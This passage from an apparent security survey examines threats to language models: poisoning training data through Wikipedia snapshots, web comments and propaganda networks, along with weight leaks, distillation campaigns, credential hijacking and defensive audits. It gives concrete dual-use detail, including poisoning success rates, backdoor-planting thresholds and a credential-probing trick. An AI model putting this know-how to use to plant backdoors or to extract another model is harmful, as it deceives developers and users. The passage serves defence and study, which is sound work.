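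Before attempting an attack, a tester can use a few queries to check whether the interface offers log-probabilities, a logit bias, full reasoning or control over the start of a reply. Each of these makes some form of extraction easier. The tester has to repeat the check when the provider changes the interface.

Extraction attacks don't test the security of a model's stored weights, so a model that resisted all of them could still be easy to steal.

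## Measurements of poisoning on the live web

Laboratory studies of poisoning start with data that already contain the poison. Hu and colleagues, for instance, assume that their documents enter the training corpus at random positions. In practice, an outsider would first have to put the text on a web page, wait for a crawler (a program that collects pages) to copy it, and get it past the developer's filters. Some researchers have measured how often these steps succeed, mostly without planting anything. Others have looked for material that propagandists have already put online.

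### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show how an outsider could be confident of getting material into well-known datasets, and it described two ways to do so.

The first attack affects datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. The publisher of an image dataset typically lists each image's address and caption, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains can send a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, would have cost $60.

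To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the chosen picture 60% of the time.

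The second route matters more for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and publishes regular snapshots, which many training corpora include. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could use the previous snapshot to predict when an article would be copied, usually to within half an hour.

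Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. They based this on their predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo changes. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take nearly 4,000 edits, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans might well stop such an attempt.

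Six of the image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) for every image, and the most popular download program can reject images that don't match. This check also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because site owners resize and re-encode pictures. For Wikipedia, the team recommended copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot while editors check it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

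Neither fix works for the web in general, where pages change all the time and no trusted editor checks them.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could get text into that much larger part by posting comments under other people's articles. They split the process into three steps:

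P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. In saved copies, they replaced real comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words in total. They then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3. The last column shows what would happen to a million crawled pages.

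| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | About 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | About 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | About 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | About 1,300 |

The three filters remove most of the pages, but they evaluate each page as a whole and don't check for poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Having GPT-4.1 reword comments over several rounds to help them pass didn't significantly raise the pass rate.

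Graf and colleagues point out that the final figure, 0.13% of all pages, is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. But to reach it, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments. That would take about 68 million comments for a Common Crawl release, which holds roughly 2 billion pages according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would reach about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

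The same data are more worrying if the attacker wants a fixed number of documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker can skip them. About 4% of comments posted on crawled pages would reach the corpus (0.719 × 0.055), so getting 250 in would take roughly 6,300 comments, if no moderator deleted them first.

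The number 250 comes from an experiment with gibberish, whereas the planted comments were fluent English. The difference matters if a developer uses a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and the trigger for a harmful-answer backdoor in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may therefore stop many conventional backdoors while letting through ordinary false claims. Hu and colleagues' poison, which reads like technical documentation, might also survive rewriting more often than gibberish, but nobody seems to have tested this.

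### What the comments did to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text containing comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model rated a statement favouring the promoted company as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the results for their smallest and largest models, before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

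| Poison as a share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before | After | 1.3 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The comments clearly changed the larger model's preferences, even at the lowest rate, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining effect of two or three points is weak evidence because the researchers used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. It also shrank as models grew, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger.

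These percentages are shares of tokens, while the 0.13% is a share of pages. If an average page has 1,000 tokens and a planted comment has about 50, poisoning 0.13% of pages would poison 0.0065% of tokens. These results suggest that even a campaign that large would barely influence a fine-tuned model of this size. Models used by the public are far larger, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond.

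Graf and colleagues did not post comments on real websites, to avoid harming the sites' users. They posted automatically to local copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and the default settings let the comments through. Real sites may have spam filters and moderators that a saved page doesn't show, so the 3.4% in the first step is probably too high. The researchers also tested only one set of filters, and large AI companies' crawlers may collect different pages.

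Advertisements turned out not to be a viable route for poisoning. An attacker can buy space on thousands of sites at once, but the researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. A browser normally fetches the advert by running a script after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts.

### Propaganda in the archive

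Someone may already be trying to influence models on a large scale. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. The model's developers excluded these sites from its training data.

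Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Newport and Jankowicz (2025), in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, are among those who think the articles are really meant for language models. That would explain the huge output, but the sites could also publish so much because a sponsor pays them by the article.

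DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that investigates disinformation, searched the Common Crawl archive for articles from the network's main English-language site. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

To find out whether such material gets into a model, DFRLab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The investigators typed the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. Most Pravda articles appeared after this model's knowledge cutoff in December 2023, so they tried older propaganda:

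- The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced none of the articles tested from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites. Those pages load their text with scripts, so Common Crawl had saved empty shells. It did reproduce press releases linked to the network, which don't depend on scripts.

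DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised LLM training data. The RT result is good evidence that this model trained on the article, since it could not otherwise have reproduced the wording. But a model that can reproduce an article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about Ukraine, and for the Pravda network DFRLab has shown only that the pages are in the archive. The failure with Reliable Russian News is also hard to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the exact words.

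### Learned in training or found by search

Most of the evidence about the Pravda network comes from chatbots that can search the web. When such a chatbot repeats a false claim, it may have learned the claim in training or just found it in a search. A company can block a site from its search results at once, but removing a claim from the model's weights may mean retraining the model.

In the best-known audit, from March 2025, the misinformation tracker NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) reported this under a headline about flooded training data, but the NewsGuard sentence it quoted was about "retrieved data". Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also cites the audit and states that the network's content enters training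 data. However, NewsGuard examined only the chatbots' answers. The stories it tested ran up to February 2025, so the newest were a few weeks old and almost certainly too recent for any of the models to have trained on. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, now describes the tactic, known as LLM grooming, in terms of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a smaller audit, found much less. In April 2025, it put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question eight times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 (8%), but only four of those answers used them to support a false claim. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal retest in November that found no Pravda sources.

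Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that warned about a false claim as repeating it. Those are serious faults, but the two audits also used mostly different questions, so their results aren't estimates of the same rate. Both tested chatbots from early 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

Almost all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of questions. That argument doesn't hold for training, because a model would also learn most from Pravda on subjects that few others cover. The citations show that search returned Pravda pages.

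Gemini's results are harder to explain. It gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but never cited a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, retrieved them from a site outside the network, or guessed.

An auditor could narrow this down by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, search was probably responsible. If it remains, the model either learned it or guessed, and the answer won't show which page, if any, the claim came from. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes a more controlled test, in which the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 on state media or general web text and compared their answers. This isolates the effect of training, but only in models whose extra data the researchers chose.

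### From propaganda to a hidden trigger

The 40,000 archived Pravda pages are 160 times as many as the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in the laboratory. If filters let through 5% of the pages, 2,000 would remain. The network's operators could therefore have put a secret trigger into more pages than the laboratory attack used, even after filtering. DFRLab reports no sign of a trigger, but counting pages and testing for memorised articles wouldn't reveal one.

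Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks of the first kind they had described. In two image datasets, they looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one such domain in the first dataset, and it belonged to a domain trader who was showing adverts. In the second, LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. These results are mildly reassuring about image datasets in 2022, but the search did not cover comments or other text.

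Propaganda is easier to find than a backdoor because it makes its claims openly, often on sites that investigators have already listed. TildeOpen's developers could exclude the Pravda network by its domain names, but that method wouldn't stop an attacker who spread a trigger through comments on thousands of unrelated sites. The web is open enough for an outsider to try this, but none of these measurements shows that a frontier model now in use contains a deliberate backdoor.

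## Recorded cases of stolen models and abused capacity

The public record is clearer for model theft and overload than for poisoning. Developers have confirmed that model weights leaked, accused named companies of copying models through ordinary accounts, and described intruders who ran models at other people's expense. Most of these reports come from the victims, who chose what to publish.

### Leaked weights

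In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Many approved applicants already had the weights, so the leak probably didn't require a break-in.

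In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, whose weights the French company Mistral had not released. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had released a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2.

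Comparing Miqu's answers with Mistral Medium's helped to identify the leaked model, but only because the leaker had already published it. Nobody could have discovered the leak by prompting Mistral Medium alone.

In an earlier case, NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, reported in October 2022 that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its image models soon circulated online.

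All three cases became public because someone gave the files away. A competitor or an intelligence service that stole weights would probably keep quiet, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen. No confirmed theft of a leading language model's weights seems to have become public since Miqu. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-linked hacking groups and influence operations that Google tracks. This finding is mildly reassuring, but it covers only known groups and attacks that Google noticed.

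### The former Google engineer

The charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, concerned the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights, though his case is sometimes mentioned alongside model theft. Ding allegedly copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. He had secretly joined two AI companies in China while still at Google. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors hadn't shown he meant to use them to benefit his company or China.

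A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

According to the indictment, Ding began copying files in May 2022. Google found those early uploads only when it searched his network activity, after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then, the evidence had been in Google's records for about a year and a half.

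### Accusations of large-scale distillation

Three US developers described distillation campaigns in February 2026. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its next model on outputs from US models and of disguising how it got them, according to Taipei Times (2026). The same day, Google described a campaign against Gemini. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

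| Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on censored topics |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Google | Nobody named | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |

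These campaigns were far larger than the controlled experiments on distillation. MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of Anthropic's total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1%.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and metadata (information sent with each request). Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

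An outsider could not have seen any of this. The prompts also looked harmless individually. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of accounts.

That comparison is uncertain because Anthropic had to judge which requests belonged to a campaign. The accused companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to people who can't or don't want to buy it directly. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic's count may therefore include some of those customers' ordinary use and miss copying that looked like ordinary use.

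Google Threat Intelligence Group says its systems detected the campaign against Gemini in real time and protected the model's full reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to write its reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in other languages, but didn't say who. It attributes extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

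Others lost some of this detail when they repeated the accusations. In written testimony for a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google, among others, had accused Chinese companies, but the Google report he cited contains no accusation of distillation against any Chinese company. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of corporate law, but in its post Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

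### What outsiders could check

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that training on US models' answers had spread from universities into industry. In a 2024 paper cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

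This is good independent evidence of distillation, because the people who did it published the details. It doesn't confirm the networks of fake accounts or the numbers of queries that Anthropic claimed, since people who want to hide a campaign won't describe it in a paper.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling US AI models: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

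For each company, the agencies list the US models it used and the skills it copied. The entry for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or given the wrong end date.

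The agencies also mix different kinds of use. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released. Their account of MiniMax includes the company's use of Claude Code for its own programming, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't in itself distillation. This doesn't disprove the main accusation, but it makes the advisory a weaker check on the developers' claims, especially since the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records.

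### Replies from China

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude on an industrial scale to build its Kimi K3 model, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, where it denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and said that distillation was common in both countries.

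China's reply to the September advisory was also general. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the reply didn't address the claims about individual companies or how they had routed their requests.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times. The US side believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one reason, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

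Published examples and query counts can't settle the dispute over how much a Chinese model gained from Claude's answers. A researcher would need to train a comparable model without those answers, and probably only the developer has the data to do that.

### Government action

The US government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings. Kratsios wrote a memo about it in April 2026, ASIS International reports. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to a Reuters report cited in a commentary from Fudan University. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. By mid-October, no company had been added to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

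On 19 October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities, but the sanctions concerned Ding's case. The State Department said that the start-up programme MiraclePlus had given his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in it. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the sanctions were the second use of a law on stolen trade secrets and the first against Chinese entities. A week later, China proposed rules for punishing foreign organisations that take Chinese trade secrets.

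A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced US computing power in overseas data centres. It could slow Chinese developers whether or not they distil US models, which will make it harder to tell how well defences against copying work.

### Claims that the defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data taken by distillers by about 90–99%. One change stopped users from altering a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and named Z.AI as a company that had tried to copy Claude.

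Anthropic can measure the fall only in copying that it recognises, so the figure excludes queries from any distillers who have found a way to look like ordinary customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, so the measure also seems to be mainly about reasoning. A copier may still learn a lot from final answers.

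OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives results from an internal test instead. Automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning a model had produced in response to an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. An outside tester could in principle run a similar test, since it needs only prompts and replies, but checking the recovered text would require OpenAI's record of the real reasoning. The result shows how well the new safeguards resist those particular attackers, but not how much real copiers took before or after the change.

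One report from China suggests that such defences have had some effect. An unnamed source told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but that safeguards against distillation helped delay it, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report is useful because it doesn't come from a US developer, but it rests on one person's account. Z.AI did release another model that month, and large training projects often run late for other reasons.

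The measures could also affect honest testers. The US agencies advise providers to watch for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum use as soon as they open, and an automated safety test could easily match that description. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can send suspected copiers to a weaker model, or vary the answers they get, without telling them. A tester treated this way might publish results for a model that ordinary customers don't get. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but evaluators are much more likely than the average customer to behave like copiers.

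### Computing time at someone else's expense

Stealing access to a model is easier than stealing the model. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described an attack it called "LLMjacking", in which intruders broke into a system running an outdated web framework, stole its owner's cloud credentials and tried to use them to run AI models.

The intruders' software checked stolen credentials against ten AI services. To test whether an account could run Claude on Amazon's cloud, it requested a reply of −1 tokens. If the service returned an error about the number, the account had access, and the owner paid nothing for the failed request. The software also checked whether the owner was recording prompts. Sysdig found signs that the intruders meant to sell other people access through a proxy.

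Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That figure assumes the intruders use the account's full allowance, so it's an upper estimate rather than a recorded loss. Sysdig also sells tools for detecting such intrusions, so it has a reason to stress the worst case. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft said that a group had used stolen customer keys to generate prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI service.

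In 2023, an intruder changed the usage limits at Sourcegraph, which makes a coding assistant. According to the company, an engineer accidentally published an administrator's access token in a code change on 14 July, and the intruder used it to gain administrator rights on 30 August. A proxy application then let people use the language models behind Sourcegraph's service for free. Its users opened free accounts and asked the intruder to raise their limits. Posts about the application drew nearly 2 million views.

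Sourcegraph's security team noticed the jump in traffic the same day and shut the intruder out. It also temporarily lowered the request limits for all free users, so some honest users lost capacity. The limits had worked as designed until someone with administrator rights changed them. Sending prompts from a normal account would have shown that the limits existed, but not that a working administrator token had been public for almost seven weeks.

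ChatGPT suffered outages in November 2023, just after OpenAI announced new features. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first warned that heavy demand would make the service unstable. OpenAI then reported abnormal traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a service with requests. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Users could see that ChatGPT was failing but could not tell whether the cause was an attack or heavy demand. The outages are also not good evidence for the attacks researchers have tested using prompts that require heavy computation, since ordinary floods of traffic can take down any website.

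### How the cases came to light

| Case | First sign | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | A public download link | The files |
| Miqu | A public upload | The files, and their resemblance to Mistral Medium |
| Ding | News of his company, followed by a search of Google's logs | His presentation to investors |
| Campaigns against Claude and Gemini | The providers' traffic and account records | Nothing until the providers published |
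| Stolen cloud credentials | Unusual activity in cloud logs, or a high bill | Nothing in the model's answers |
| Sourcegraph | A jump in traffic | Posts advertising free access |
| ChatGPT | Failed requests and abnormal traffic | The outage, but not its cause |

None of these cases was first discovered through routine testing of a model's answers, partly because neither theft nor a hijacked account changes those answers. The list omits cases that nobody discovered or that victims didn't disclose, so it can't show how often logs and bills reveal a theft.

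The companies that publish also have reasons to choose some cases over others. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for controls on chip exports, which would hold back the companies it accuses. OpenAI made its case to lawmakers while competing with DeepSeek for users. Neither interest makes the accusations false, and the companies that run the models have the relevant logs, but these interests may affect whom they name. Google says that private companies all over the world have tried to extract its models, yet the companies that US developers and agencies name in the cases here are all Chinese. Chinese developers may be responsible for most of the copying, or US companies may be more reluctant to name customers and partners at home.

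Victims of stolen credentials have an incentive to stay quiet, because a public report would reveal their own poor security. Chinese companies have strong reasons to deny distillation or say nothing. Outsiders can compare the public claims with release dates and published papers, but the companies making the accusations hold the account records that would settle most of these disputes.

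## Inspecting the system from inside

An evaluator inside the company can examine the training data, the servers and the stored weights directly. How much this reveals depends on the attack. A company can reproduce an overload on spare servers in an afternoon, but nobody can read a corpus of a trillion tokens to look for poisoned data. An access log with no suspicious entries doesn't prove that the weights haven't been stolen.

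### Tracing the training data

A good record of training data lists each document's source, when it was collected, which filters it went through and when it was used in training. A checksum, or hash, shows whether a file has changed since the checksum was recorded, and the publisher's digital signature shows who released the file. Neither shows whether the data were clean to begin with. For example, if a vandal edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the snapshot's signature will still be valid.

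Records are most useful once somebody has a suspicion. If a user reports a string that makes a model misbehave, an investigator can search the corpus for the string, look up which sites it came from and check everything else from those sites. If the developer saved copies of the model during training (checkpoints), the investigator can also test the string on those. As long as the backdoor appeared suddenly and then persisted, about ten tests are enough to find where it began among 1,000 checkpoints, because each test halves the range. This narrows the search to a thousandth of the data. If the poison was spread evenly through the corpus, the tests show only when the model had seen enough of it to misbehave.

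Without a suspicious string to search for, an inspector is unlikely to find poisoned documents by reading a random sample. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, someone who reads 100,000 random documents has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of them. A 95% chance would require reading about 12 million.

Post-training data are much easier to check. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, 90 poisoned examples among 4,500 refusals were enough to plant a backdoor. An auditor who read a random sample of 150 of the 4,500 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, and a helpful answer to a harmful request would stand out among the refusals.

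### Why a filter has to catch almost everything

Developers run web pages through automatic filters, and an attacker can respond by publishing more pages. If developers collect N poisoned documents and the filter misses a share m of them, N × m reach the model. The table shows how good the filter must be to let through fewer than 250, the number of documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

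| Poisoned documents collected | Share the filter must catch | Test documents it must catch without a miss to support this |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% | 11 |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% | About 120 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% | About 1,200 |
| 1 million | More than 99.975% | About 12,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three (or the exact formula behind it) at 95% confidence. A filter that catches all 1,000 test documents could still miss 0.3% of similar ones, or 300 in 100,000.

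The calculation also assumes that the attacker's documents resemble the test documents. A real attacker can test different wordings on public filters and publish only the kind that gets through, so the filter might miss nearly all of the documents. The number 250 also doesn't apply to every attack. Hu and colleagues' malicious command needed far more poison, and with the rare string, cutting the supply of poison tenfold almost stopped the attack. A filter that catches 90% is a serious obstacle to a backdoor like that.

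False alarms matter less when filtering training data than when searching for poisoned models, because developers already discard most of what they crawl. A stricter filter also removes some good text, but nobody has to investigate each rejected page.

The AI Exchange, OWASP's technical guide, also lists adding training data as a control for developers. More data may help in other ways, but it's a weak defence against an attack that needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is.

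### Deliberate test poisoning

A developer can measure its own defences by attacking them:

1. One team writes harmless poisoned documents with a secret trigger and adds them to a copy of the incoming data, before any filtering.
2. The usual software filters the data, and the team counts how many poisoned documents survive.
3. The team trains a small model on the result, and a second one on the same data without the poison.
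4. Another team, which doesn't know the trigger, examines both models and has to say which is poisoned.

This gives evidence that an outsider can't get. It tests the developer's actual filters and provides a clean model, which testers of commercial systems almost never have. If the detection team fails, the company knows that its methods can miss at least one kind of backdoor.

A success is harder to interpret. The test model has to be small, so the result may not hold for large ones. The result also applies only to the kinds of poison the first team thought of. The developer also has to keep the test documents out of the real corpus to avoid poisoning its own product.

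### Overloading a private copy

To test for denial of service, the company sets up a copy of its service with the same software, settings and limits, and replays real traffic on it. The replay needs only the timing and length of customers' requests, so the evaluator doesn't have to read them. The evaluator then adds requests that need a lot of computing, first from one account and then from many, until ordinary users' waiting times pass an agreed limit. Useful measurements include the wait for the first token, how full the cache is, how many requests the server interrupts and how much the extra computing costs. For agents, the test should also include a tool that returns long results and keeps triggering more calls.

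The test measures how many resource-intensive requests the service can handle per minute, which no outsider can learn safely. Evaluators can repeat it after every change and observe the damage directly instead of inferring it from traces.

The copy is usually much smaller than the real service, so a test on it can overstate or understate the risk. Wang and colleagues' attack delayed users on two GPUs but failed on eight, so the evaluator has to scale the attack to the size of the copy. A small copy may also leave out a shared component, such as the login system, that would fail first in a real attack.

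The evaluator can review settings to check whether limits apply to each account or to linked accounts together, whether particular customers are exempt, and who can change the limits. The last check matters because Sourcegraph's intruder got around working limits by becoming an administrator. Logs can show past attacks and how quickly staff noticed them. If they show no attacks, the service may be strong, or it may never have faced a determined attacker.

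### RAND's catalogue and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with more than 30 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The list includes extraction and distillation. The report does not cover poisoning or attacks on availability, so a company could do very well by RAND's standards and still have no protection against either.

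RAND also defines five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
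| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

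An inspector can check many of these measures by counting the copies of the weights, listing the people who can access them and hiring a team to try to steal the weights. A successful theft would prove that the defences have a flaw, but a flaw may remain even if the team fails, because its time and money are limited. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, and a single forgotten copy on a less secure machine can make the other defences irrelevant.

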